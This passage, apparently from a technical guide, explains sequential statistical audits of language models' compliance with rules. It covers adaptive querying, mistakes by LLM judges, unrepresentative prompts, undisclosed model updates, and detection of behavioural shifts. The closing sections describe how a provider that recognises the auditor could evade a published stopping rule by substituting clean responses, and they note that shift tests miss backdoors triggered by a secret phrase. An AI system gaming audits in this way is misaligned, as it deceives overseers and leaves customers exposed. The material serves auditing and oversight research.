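This saves queries even when all the broken rules have the same violation rate. Under equal allocation, each intact rule gets as many queries as the broken ones need for a verdict, and most rules are usually intact. Jamieson and Jain simulated normally distributed data and counted the samples needed to find 95% of the true effects at a 5% FDR. In every setting, equal allocation needed at least about three times as many samples as their method, even when it stopped sampling effects it had already found. A leading commercial platform for online experiments has used an algorithm based on their method.

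The method cannot show that a rule is met. Jamieson and Jain allow the intact cases to lie exactly at the threshold, where no amount of data can distinguish them from cases slightly above it. For the same reason, the auditor can never declare the list of violations complete. But the upper limits support weaker claims, for example that any violation missing from the list exceeds the tolerance by at most 4 percentage points.

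Their proof uses p-values and needs a correction for the dependence that adaptive choice creates. Xu and colleagues choose queries the same way but use e-processes and e-BH for the findings. They prove that their method needs the same order of samples, and their simulations show equal or better performance. Separating the choice of queries from the evidence also lets several auditors work on the same rules at once.

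Xu and colleagues also suggest greedily querying the undecided rule with the most evidence against it. This finds obvious violations quickly, but a broken rule that starts with a few clean responses may not be queried again for a long time.

*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, published in September 2026, introduces a method called e-value-based posterior sampling (e-PS) to avoid this. After querying each rule once, the auditor repeats three steps:

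1. For every undecided rule, divide the logarithm of its evidence by its number of queries.
2. Draw a random number from a normal distribution centred on the result. The spread is wide for rules with few queries and narrows as queries accumulate.
3. Query the rule with the highest draw.

Suppose the auditor looks for violations by betting on a rate of 20%. A rule with four violations in ten responses has gained an average of 0.21 per query, and a rule with none in ten has lost an average of 0.12. The first rule will usually get the next query, but the random draw sometimes selects the second. Once a rule becomes a finding, the auditor stops querying it, so it stays on the list of findings.

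*Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* compares e-PS with the greedy choice and with random choice among the undecided hypotheses. The main simulations used 50 hypotheses, each with a 10% chance of a real effect, and an FDR limit of 5%. Across 500 runs, e-PS found a much larger share of the real effects than random choice in every setting. It generally beat the greedy choice too, by a margin that grew over time.

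Two further experiments used real data with an FDR limit of 10%. In the first, the task was to find which of 140 jokes had a negative average rating, and e-PS found more of these jokes than either alternative at the same budget. In the second, the task was to find the watermarked ones among 500 streams of text from the language model OPT-1.3B, about a fifth of which were watermarked. Each query revealed one more token, a word or part of a word. The greedy choice led at first because it picked out the obvious cases, but e-PS later overtook it, so an auditor with a very small budget may do better with the greedy choice.

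If the only question is whether the model breaks any rule, the auditor can pool the evidence. SPRUCE, a method proposed by Sandoval and colleagues, multiplies the evidence from all the queries into a single e-process against the hypothesis that the model meets every rule. To find the rule on which that evidence grows fastest, it estimates the best possible growth rate for each rule, adds a bonus for rules with few queries, and queries the rule with the highest total.

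As the error level approaches zero, the ratio of SPRUCE's average number of queries to the number needed by an auditor who knew from the start which rule to query and how to bet approaches one. For a rule that the model breaks 30% of the time, that auditor would need 20 queries at the 5% level, compared with 44 for an auditor who tests the rule separately with the Bonferroni threshold of 920.

An audit at the 5% level is far from that limit. Querying each of the 46 rules once already takes more than 20 queries. At a 10% tolerance, if the auditor sets the exploration parameter ζ to 1, the bonus is about 10 after 20 queries per rule, while the growth rate for the rule with a 30% violation rate is 0.15. SPRUCE would then spread its queries almost evenly for a very long time. A much smaller ζ reduces the bonus, but the auditor would have to choose it by simulation. As with other pooled tests,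 an alarm doesn't identify the broken rule.

The right method depends on the purpose of the audit:

| Aim of the audit | Which rule to query next | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on every rule | Any undecided rule | Elimination |
| No rule on the wrong side, with a fixed budget | The rule with the least certain side | APT |
| As few rules as possible on the wrong side, with a fixed budget | Uncertain rules, with a preference for those with few queries | LSA |
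| A list of broken rules | The rule most likely to prove broken soon | Jamieson and Jain's method, or e-PS |
| An answer to whether any rule is broken | The rule on which pooled evidence grows fastest | SPRUCE |

### A complete audit procedure

A public compliance audit usually needs both kinds of verdict and has a limited budget. The procedure below combines elimination with a cap, using the thresholds for 46 rules, a 10% tolerance and a 5% error level. The audit takes at most 9,200 queries, and roughly 4,000 if the model breaks 40 rules 2% of the time, two rules 30% of the time and the other four at rates close to the tolerance.

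1. Write down each rule's prompt distribution, tolerance and severity weight, and register the plan publicly before the first query.
2. Set the threshold for "violated" at 920 for every rule, which limits the chance of even one false accusation to 5%. Use e-BH for "met", which limits the expected share of false passes to 5%.
3. Fix the bets. For "met", split the starting stake equally between violation rates of 2% and 5%. For "violated", split it between 15% and 30%.
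4. Set a cap of 200 queries per rule.
5. Send 20 queries for each rule, with prompts drawn at random from its distribution. If a response counts towards several rules, enter all its labels together. Update both e-processes for each rule.
6. Declare a rule violated once its evidence reaches 920, and stop querying it. Set a rule aside once its evidence for "met" reaches 23, which is the e-BH threshold if 40 rules pass.
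7. For each remaining rule, add half a violation to the count and divide by the number of responses plus one. Use this estimate in the query-count formula to predict how many more queries the likelier verdict needs. A rule with 20 clean responses needs roughly 30 more by this estimate, while a rule with two violations in 20 needs thousands.
8. Query the rule with the highest severity weight per predicted query. No theorem shows that this order is the best, but the error guarantees don't depend on it. If people label the responses, send a batch of ten for that rule instead of a single query.
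9. Repeat steps 6 to 8 until every rule is decided, set aside or at its cap, or until the money runs out.
10. Apply e-BH to the "met" evidence for all 46 rules. If too few rules have reached 23 for them to pass together, spend any remaining queries on the rules set aside, up to the cap, and apply e-BH again.
11. Record every other rule as undecided. Publish the number of queries, the number of violations, the evidence and the confidence interval for all 46 rules, including the undecided ones.

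## What if the judge that labels responses makes mistakes?

A sequential test limits the chance of a false conclusion about how often the judge reports violations. If the judge mislabels some responses, that rate can differ from how often the model commits violations. In the running example, if the judge wrongly flags 10% of clean responses, even a model that never breaks the rule can't be expected to pass. The auditor can correct for these errors with a random sample of human labels, but with a mediocre judge this takes about as many human labels as using no judge at all.

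### How judge errors become false verdicts

The detection rate is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean responses that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the rate the auditor sees:

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose the judge detects 90% of violations and has a 10% false-alarm rate. A model that breaks the rule 5% of the time will then appear to break it 14% of the time (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). An auditor who tests this rate against the 10% tolerance will eventually wrongly declare the rule violated, after about 370 queries on average with the best bet. The mistake becomes more likely as the auditor collects more data, with roughly 30% of such audits making it within 200 queries and about 95% within 1,000.

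When violations are rare, false alarms distort the observed rate much more than missed violations do, because almost all responses are clean. But a lenient judge can still cause false passes. If it misses half the violations and raises no false alarms, a true violation rate of 12% looks like 6%, and the rule passes after about 290 queries.

Real judges disagree enough for their mistakes to matter. In SpecEval, Ahmed and colleagues found gaps of more than 9 percentage points between two judges' scores for the same model on the same specification.

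### Adjusting the tolerance

If the auditor knows both error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects accuracy scores in a similar way, and its intervals account for uncertainty in both the audited responses and the human-labelled sample used to estimate the judge's error rates.

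Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, leave the observed rate alone and move the tolerance. Let d be the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and q the tolerance. A model exactly at the tolerance has an observed rate of

q′ = f + (d − f) × q,

which is 18% in the example. The model with an observed rate of 14% is therefore within the tolerance. If the auditor knew d and f exactly, an e-process would need about 520 judge labels to pass it, compared with 179 perfect labels.

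In practice, people label a small calibration sample, the judge labels the same responses, and the auditor estimates d and f from the comparison. The judge then labels a much larger set. The model passes if its observed rate there is below

q′ − 1.645 × √[q′(1 − q′)/n + q² d(1 − d)/m₁ + (1 − q)² f(1 − f)/m₀],

where n is the number of judge labels in the large set, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of violations and clean responses in the calibration sample. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5% error level. The three terms under the root account for chance variation in the judge-labelled set, in the estimated detection rate and in the estimated false-alarm rate.

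In the example, there are 10,000 judge labels and 100 human labels, five of them violations. The limit is 12.9%, and the model's 14% is too high to pass. Almost all of the margin comes from the small human sample, so adding judge labels would hardly help.

Feng and colleagues also derive when their test is more likely to pass a compliant model than a test that uses only the human labels. For a true rate p, the condition is

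(d − f)² > [q² d(1 − d)/p + (1 − q)² f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

Here the left side is 0.64 and the right side is about 2, so the auditor would do better to ignore the judge and test the 100 human labels directly. With the same detection rate, the judge would be useful only if its false-alarm rate were below about 2%.

The researchers tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers. The rate of false passes stayed near the intended 5%, and the method beat human labels alone when the judge was reliable. Prediction-powered methods, described below, usually did better. A version given the judge's exact error rates did best, which shows how much performance is lost by having to estimate them.

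Their theorem limits false passes to 5% plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. It relies on normal approximations, which are poor when the calibration sample contains only a few violations. The test also assumes a fixed number of labels. To stop early, an auditor could use half the permitted error for a lower confidence limit on q′ and the other half for an e-process that tests the judge's labels against that limit.

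### Mixing judge labels with random human labels

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, avoid estimating the judge's error rates. The judge labels every response, and a person also labels each one with a known probability π. If no person labels the response, the evidence is multiplied by the usual factor for the judge's label. If a person does, it is multiplied by

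judge's factor + (human's factor − judge's factor) / π.

The correction appears with probability π and is divided by π, so on average it replaces the judge's factor with the human one. If the model violates the rule, the average factor is therefore at most 1, however bad the judge is. A judge that labelled at random would slow the audit without raising the chance of a false verdict. The auditor can replace the judge midway, as long as each change uses only past data.

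The evidence must never become negative, which limits the bets an auditor can make. With the earlier bet on a 2% violation rate, a clean response multiplies the evidence by 1.089 and a violation multiplies it by 0.2. If people label half the responses and find a violation that the judge missed, the combined factor is 1.089 − (1.089 − 0.2)/0.5, or about −0.69. Csillag and colleagues therefore require π to be at least 1 − (smallest factor / largest factor), which for this bet means people must label at least 82% of the responses. If people are to label only 10%, the auditor can bet on a rate no lower than 9.1%, so each response adds little evidence.

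The table shows the average number of human labels needed to pass a rule at the 5% level, assuming people label a random tenth of the responses and the bet is the best the method allows. The judge labels about ten times as many responses.

| True violation rate | Human labels only | Judge never wrong | 98% detection, 1% false alarms | 90% detection, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 | 30 | 31 | 43 |
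| 2% | 58 | 38 | 40 | 68 |
| 5% | 179 | 63 | 73 | 187 |
| 8% | 1,260 | 185 | 280 | 1,350 |

A good judge saves the most human labels when the model breaks a rule at a rate close to the tolerance. With a perfect judge, the number of human labels is roughly three divided by the distance from the tolerance, so halving the distance doubles the number instead of quadrupling it. For a rule that the model never breaks, even a perfect judge saves no labels. The judge in the last column slightly increases the number of labels needed throughout, because it is wrong more often than the model breaks the rule. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* cites a related result that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, this kind of correction can at best halve the number of human labels.

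Csillag and colleagues report cost reductions of "often 100x-1000x", but this compares their method with labelling everything. In their case studies, they labelled 1% of cases to estimate how common diabetes is, 0.5% to monitor a model that classifies forest cover, and 10% to find causal links in simulated data. With the same labelling budget, their method gave narrower intervals than using the human labels alone and detected the forest model's decline much sooner. Treating predictions as true labels gave an interval that missed the true diabetes rate, and raised an alarm about the forest model before its error rate had passed the limit.

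Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, present a method that protects against a poor judge. It spreads weight across different degrees of reliance on the judge, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and shifts weight towards whichever has gained the most evidence. In an example with a true failure rate of 10% and a limit of 12%, the method came to favour a reliance near 0.9 for a judge with 99% accuracy, 0.5 for one with 90% and zero for one with 70%. They prove that, at sufficiently strict error levels, the method needs no more human labels on average than human labelling alone.

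### Which responses people should check

People can check flagged responses more often than the rest. Suppose they check every flagged response and a random 40% of the others, using the judge from the last column, and the true rate is 5%. The auditor then needs about 250 responses to pass the rule, with about 120 human labels, a third fewer labels than the 179 needed without a judge.

Very low checking probabilities force the auditor to make tiny bets, as they did when the auditor chose prompts adaptively. This limits how far the auditor can cut checks on responses that the judge confidently calls clean. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* studies this problem for an auditor deciding whether an update changed a model's accuracy. Its method, SOLD, sets a minimum labelling probability for each prompt in proportion to how far the true outcome could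 fall below the judge's prediction.

In simulations, the usual design, which minimises the variance of the estimate, needed 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average. In the hardest case, the number of labels it needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the judge's accuracy improved from 93.3% to 99.9%, because the design checked confident predictions too rarely. Random human labelling without a judge needed 2.4 times as many labels as SOLD on factual questions and 5.4 times as many on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on which the judge was highly accurate.

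*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also makes no assumption about the judges' accuracy. Its method combines three model judges and sends people the cases whose human labels are hardest to predict. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

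Showing that a model violates a rule takes less human checking than showing that it complies. The auditor can have people check only the flagged responses, count the confirmed violations and treat everything else as clean. Missed violations can only lower this count, so a "violated" verdict remains valid without any estimate of the detection rate. For a model that breaks the rule 30% of the time, the judge with 90% detection and 10% false alarms would label about 26 responses, and people would check the nine it flagged. Without the judge, people would label 20. This method doesn't work for a "met" verdict, which requires evidence about the violations that the judge missed.

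### Why error rates may not carry over to another model

Human labels are expensive, so an auditor may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges graded answers from two models, and Fiedler calculated Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

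| Subject | Judge | J on answers by Gemma 3 12B | J on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The correction formula divides by J, so a J of 0.1 magnifies any error in the estimated rates ten times. In biology, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

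Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) explain in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* how this can happen even if the model's identity is hidden from the judge. A judge's accuracy may depend on features of the material it grades, such as length, and models differ in what they produce. They cite an analysis of web-browsing agents in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of the records but only 18–48% in the longest third. That analysis doesn't establish that length caused the drop.

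They also derive the resulting bias. If the auditor corrects with rates d₀ and f₀ from one model, and the judge's actual rates on another are d and f, the estimated violation rate is off by

[p(d − d₀) + (1 − p)(f − f₀)] / (d₀ − f₀).

Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and falsely flags 10% of compliant responses on one model, but falsely flags 15% on a second, perhaps because the second model's answers are longer. If the second model's true violation rate is 5%, correcting with the first model's error rates gives an estimate of 10.9%, and a compliant model appears to violate the rule. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority doesn't reliably help, because the majority is wrong even more often than a single judgment on material the judge usually gets wrong.

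Ameur and colleagues propose a protocol based on random human checks of the model under audit:

1. Fix the population of tasks and keep the result for each one.
2. Have people label a random pilot sample, with a known probability of selection for every response.
3. Use the pilot to measure the judge's errors on different kinds of response and to see whether the labels cover everything the model produces.
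4. Label a second random sample, favouring responses whose true label is hard to predict but giving every response at least a minimum chance.
5. Predict the label of every response from the judge's verdict and other features, correct the predictions with the human labels, and update a confidence sequence after each response.
6. If nobody can label the model's responses and the existing labels don't cover them, report a range for the rate instead of a single corrected figure.

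The researchers tested the approach on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. Correcting with shared error rates gave errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs, even though the method had the exact average error rates for the calibration data. With random human checks, the bias was below 0.3 points. Checking hard cases more often only reduced the average error from 2.3 to 2.1 points, so uniform random checks are a reasonable default. The researchers have not yet run the protocol on real agents with live judges.

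### Judges whose accuracy differs between rules

A judge's accuracy can also vary between rules, because recognising flattery takes more judgement than checking whether a response contains only one haiku. Suppose an auditor pools the human labels for 46 rules, finds an average detection rate of 90% and an average false-alarm rate of 5%, and moves the tolerance to 13.5% for all of them. If the judge's false-alarm rate on the flattery rule is 15%, a model that breaks that rule 2% of the time has an observed rate of 16.5% and eventually fails. If the false-alarm rate on another rule is only 1%, a model that breaks that rule 13% of the time has an observed rate of 12.6% and eventually passes.

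Estimating separate error rates for each rule would fix this but requires many human labels. Labeling 100 responses per rule would take 4,600 labels. Even then, a rule that the model breaks 2% of the time would have about two violations among its 100 responses, which is far too few to estimate how often the judge detects violations.

Prediction-powered e-values suit this situation better because they need no estimate of the judge's error rates. The auditor can use labels from all the rules to improve the judge, but the random human checks used for a verdict on one rule must come from that rule. For rules that the model seems to follow almost perfectly, the table suggests skipping the judge and having people label the few dozen responses needed. The judge is more useful on rules where the violation rate is closer to the tolerance, but only if the pilot shows that it raises few false alarms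 on those rules.

### Rules that people read differently

All these corrections assume that the human label is correct. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for subjective tasks, where people disagree about the right label. If a rule is vague enough to cause such disagreement, there is no single correct violation rate against which to measure the judge's errors.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) shows how much model judges can disagree. Three judges applied OpenAI's Model Spec to the same 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68–77% of the responses. The researchers attributed most disagreements to different readings of the principles, not to oversights. For example, o3 flagged a response that discussed finance for educational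 purposes without an explicit disclaimer.

If the tolerance were 40%, an auditor running a sequential test on Claude's labels would conclude after about 220 queries on average that the model violated the specification. Using the other two judges' labels, the auditor would conclude after about 700 and 1,200 queries that the model met it. Each test would keep its 5% error level if its own judge's labels were treated as correct.

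Human labellers can produce the same conflict. Suppose three people check every response against a vague rule. All three see a violation in 3% of the responses, and they disagree about another 15%. An auditor who counts a response as a violation if anyone objects will measure a violation rate of 18% and declare the rule violated after about 100 queries. An auditor who requires all three to object will measure a rate of 3% and declare the rule met after about 80 queries.

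*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests measuring a rule's ambiguity by the entropy of verdicts among "reasonable interpreters". With two possible verdicts, entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when opinion is evenly split. The paper proposes two remedies borrowed from law: rewriting the rules, and restricting how interpreters may read them, as courts do with canons of interpretation.

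An auditor usually can't rewrite a developer's rule but can run both counts. If the rule passes even when one labeller's objection is enough to count a response as a violation, the auditor can safely report "met" under every labeller's reading. If it fails even when only unanimous objections count, the auditor can safely report "violated". When the two counts disagree, as in the example, the auditor should record the rule as undecided and give vagueness as the reason, so that nobody runs more queries trying to settle it.

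## Which assumptions can fail in an audit of a deployed model?

The 5% limit on false verdicts assumes only that, given everything seen so far, the next response breaks the rule with a probability that fits the hypothesis under test. Near-identical prompts violate this assumption and, in the running example, can raise the chance of a false pass from 5% to 43%. If the provider updates the model or recognises the auditor, the verdict may be wrong about the model that customers use, even if it is right about the responses the auditor received.

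### The condition

With the bet on 2%, the next response multiplies the evidence for passing a rule by 1.089 − 0.889p on average, where p is the probability of a violation given all earlier prompts, responses and labels. So far p has been a fixed violation rate, but it can change from one query to the next. The 5% limit on false passes still holds as long as p never falls below 10%. The fairness test of Chugg and colleagues relies on the same kind of condition.

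The responses therefore don't have to be independent. But for a model that violates the rule, p has to stay at 10% or more after every possible history, including a long run of responses with no violations.

### Repeated and unrepresentative prompts

Suppose a model always breaks a rule in 10% of situations and never in the others. An auditor writes five paraphrases of each situation, and the model treats all five alike. Once the first paraphrase gets a clean response, the next four must be clean too, so p drops to zero for those queries. The evidence still reaches 20 after 36 clean responses. Those responses cover only eight situations, and the model has a 43% chance of getting through eight without a violation.

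The simplest remedy is to use one response per situation. An auditor who already has five responses per situation can average the five factors and multiply the evidence by that average, so that a clean situation counts as much as one clean response.

Varied prompts avoid this problem, but the verdict can still depend on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of everyday conversations and 40% of hostile ones. If hostile prompts make up 5% of the sample, the violation rate is about 3%, which is within the tolerance. If they make up 30%, the rate is 12.7%, which is outside it. A sequential test helps only with the first of the three requirements for a safety evaluation listed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026): enough data, test prompts that represent real use, and results that generalise beyond the particular prompts tested.

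### Searching for failures

An average violation rate can hide a serious fault. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 5% of use, and the model breaks the rule in 60% of its responses to that kind and never otherwise. Its average violation rate is 3%, so it passes if the limit is higher than that. Many auditors therefore search for failures, following each violation with more prompts like it. The raw violation rate in their sample is then not a valid estimate of the average rate in use.

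Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such a search can test. They define a failure mode as a kind of prompt that makes up at least a set share of use (5% in their experiments) and on which the model's average score is below a threshold. In a compliance audit, this would be a kind of prompt with a violation rate above the tolerance. At each step, the auditor uses all earlier results to choose a kind, draws a prompt at random from within it and labels the response. The labels bear on two opposed hypotheses:

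| | The model's hypothesis | The auditor's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No failure mode exists | By query m, the search reaches failure modes and stays on them |
| Evidence against it starts to count | At the first query | At query m |
| Meaning of a rejection | The model has a failure mode | The model has passed this search |

The auditor keeps an e-process for each hypothesis and stops when either e-process reaches 20. As with "met" and "violated" verdicts, the auditor doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the two hypotheses cannot both be true.

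The number m is the search budget, which the auditor sets in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully pass a model before the budget is spent. A search that will never find a failure mode and one that will find its first at query m can choose the same kinds of prompt and receive the same responses until then. A test that passes the first search before query m with a probability above 5% would therefore wrongly pass the second just as often. With a budget of 40 and the bet on 2%, the earliest possible pass is at query 75, after 36 clean responses counted from query 40. The auditor can still announce a failure mode at any time.

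The experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated answers. The threshold was 85% accuracy, and accuracy on chemistry questions was lowered by different amounts. An adaptive auditor retrained a small neural network after every label to predict which questions the system would get wrong, and concentrated on those. It found the failures much more often than auditors who sampled evenly across known groups or who fixed their search after a pilot. The most powerful e-process updated its estimate of the failure rate as labels arrived and spread its stake over many possible starting points, so an unproductive early search did not use up the whole stake. An auditor who knew where the fault was needed only 15 to 25 labels.

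The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. People had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The system's output matched their labels 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The threshold was 83%, so an audit of the average would have passed the system. The adaptive auditor was not given the categories' accuracy, but it sampled the least accurate ones most often. The learning e-process detected the problem with fewer labels than every other method except one that was given the weak categories in advance.

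In the GPQA experiment, auditors with weak search strategies frequently passed systems that had failure modes. These passes were not statistical errors, because a pass applies only to the particular search that was run. It shows only that the search did not stay on failure modes throughout its later queries. In the running example, suppose a search spends a tenth of its later queries on prompts with a 30% violation rate and the rest on prompts the model handles perfectly. It sees violations 3% of the time and will eventually pass the model.

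Kaur's analysis gives a way to measure the strength of evidence from a failed search, which depends on how differently the search performs on good and bad models. If it finds a violation in 90% of bad models and 10% of good ones, finding nothing is nine times as likely with a good model. If it finds one in 20% of bad models and 5% of good ones, finding nothing is only about 1.2 times as likely with a good model. A search that finds violations in 90% of both kinds provides no evidence about whether a model is good or bad, despite its high success rate.

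Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of a large budget, a pass certifies the model as a whole if the search is sure to settle on a failure mode whenever one exists. An auditor with a few dozen queries can rarely show that the search meets this condition. If the auditor writes the prompts or has a model generate them, the test also covers only the kinds of prompt that the auditor or model produces. It may find a failure that is much rarer than 5% in real use, or miss one that the auditor or model rarely prompts for.

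### When the model changes during the audit

Providers do not always disclose changes to deployed models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, with none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, although Nebius told them that it makes changes regularly. At the average rate, a month-long audit has about a 7% chance of spanning an undisclosed change.

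A deployed model's behavior may change because of further training, a new system prompt or compression to save money, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists changes to the tools and documents a system uses and to its refusal policy.

If the violation rate changes during an audit, the meaning of the accumulated evidence depends on how the auditor bets. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* (2026) uses betting to test a strong hypothesis, which must hold at every step, and confidence sequences to test a weak one about the average so far. If an auditor adjusts the bets as labels arrive, a "met" verdict shows only that the violation rate was below 10% for at least some of the queries.

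With a fixed bet, or a fixed mixture of bets, the 5% limit also applies to the claim that the average violation rate over the queries so far is below 10%. The average factor for a query with violation probability p is 1.089 − 0.889p. For a given average probability across queries, the product of these factors is largest when all the probabilities are equal, and it is at most 1 if they average 10% or more. Varying the rate around the same average therefore cannot help the model pass.

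The earlier beta-binomial interval assumes a constant rate. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives intervals for the average rate so far, even if the rate changes, but their coverage is only approximate in small samples.

A verdict about a model's average violation rate can be correct but misleading if the model changes during the audit. Suppose a model breaks a rule 2% of the time and the first 30 responses are clean, which brings the evidence to 12.9. An update then raises the violation rate to 15%. Six more clean responses are enough for a "met" verdict, and the updated model produces six in a row 38% of the time. The verdict is correct for the audit as a whole, because the average rate over the 36 queries is about 4%. But customers now use a model that would have passed less than 0.5% of the time if the auditor had started again after the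 update. When a provider announces an update, the auditor should restart the evidence at 1 and report each version separately.

Stopping early makes unannounced changes harder to notice. If the model changes halfway through the audit, the verdicts on rules the auditor has already finished testing apply to the old version, and the other verdicts apply to a mixture of both. The auditor gets no warning because the queries on the finished rules have stopped.

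### Reopening closed rules

An auditor can check a closed rule by comparing the current model with the one that passed. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a sequential test for this:

1. Give both models the same prompt and score each response from 0 to 1 for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity.
2. Feed both scores to a small neural network that has learned from earlier responses to tell the two models apart.
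3. Multiply the evidence by 1 + (network's output for the old model − its output for the new one), divided by exp(ε). The tolerance ε sets how large a change the auditor is willing to ignore.
4. Raise an alarm if the evidence reaches 20. Otherwise retrain the network and continue.

If the change is within the tolerance, the test has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. If the change is larger, the test eventually detects it, provided the network learns well enough. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. For the Llama 3 versions closest to the original, the test detected the change in toxicity in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 samples. It needed fewer samples to detect larger changes, and the false alarm rate stayed below 4%.

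For yes-or-no labels, the evidence depends only on the pairs in which one model breaks the rule and the other keeps it. If an update raises the violation rate from 2% to 20%, the test with the best bet detects the change after about 35 pairs on average. Detecting a rise from 2% to 6% takes about 280 pairs, even though the model would still meet the rule. An alarm is therefore a reason to audit the rule again, but not enough to declare it violated. The auditor also needs access to the old model or saved responses from it. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase activates.

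An auditor without the old model can keep testing the new one against the tolerance, but an ordinary e-process is poorly suited to long monitoring. Suppose the auditor bets on a 20% violation rate and the model breaks the rule 2% of the time for 200 queries. The e-value typically falls to about two billionths. If the violation rate then jumps to 30%, the e-value needs about 190 more queries to reach 20, compared with 26 from a fresh start.

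An e-detector avoids this by adding one dollar to the stake before every response:

new evidence = (1 + old evidence) × factor for the response.

Some of the stake is then always recent, no matter when the change occurs. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to cases where normal behaviour is known only from a sample. In the paper's experiments, 30 earlier observations were enough to keep false alarms under control. A compliance audit doesn't need such a sample, because it compares the model's behaviour with the tolerance.

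Unlike the guarantee for a verdict, this one concerns the average time before a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000, a model that stays within the tolerance produces at least 1,000 responses on average before a false alarm. A false alarm will probably occur eventually, so the auditor should confirm each alarm with a fresh test. At that threshold, the auditor would detect a jump to a 30% violation rate in under 60 responses on average.

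General change monitors are a cheaper first step, because one monitor serves all 46 rules. Chauvin and colleagues' method costs about 14 cents per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it needs. The monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text of the responses. It sends 800 short requests every few hours, compares the responses with a baseline and sets a new baseline after each detected change. It raised an alarm for one provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware. Such a switch may not affect compliance, and a change in compliance with a single rule might be too small for a general monitor to detect.

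A provider may also send only some requests to a different model. Zhang and colleagues, whose IRIS audit detects such routing, describe the endpoint's output as a mixture of the two models' outputs. If 70% of requests go to a model with a 2% violation rate and 30% to one with a 25% rate, the endpoint's rate is 8.9%, which is within the tolerance even though the second model's rate is well outside it. A verdict therefore applies to the endpoint rather than to the model named on it. If the provider uses a cheaper model mainly at busy times, an audit run at night will miss it, so the auditor should spread queries randomly over the day and week.

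### Providers that recognise the auditor

A provider may also react to the audit itself. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

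Such a provider can learn from a published stopping rule how long it has to behave well. In the running example, testing of a compliance rule ends after 36 responses without a violation. A model with a 15% violation rate would produce about five violations in 36 responses, so the provider would have to replace only those. The test would work as intended, since the violation rate in the responses sent to the auditor would be close to zero.

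Auditors can make this harder in several ways, none of which is complete.

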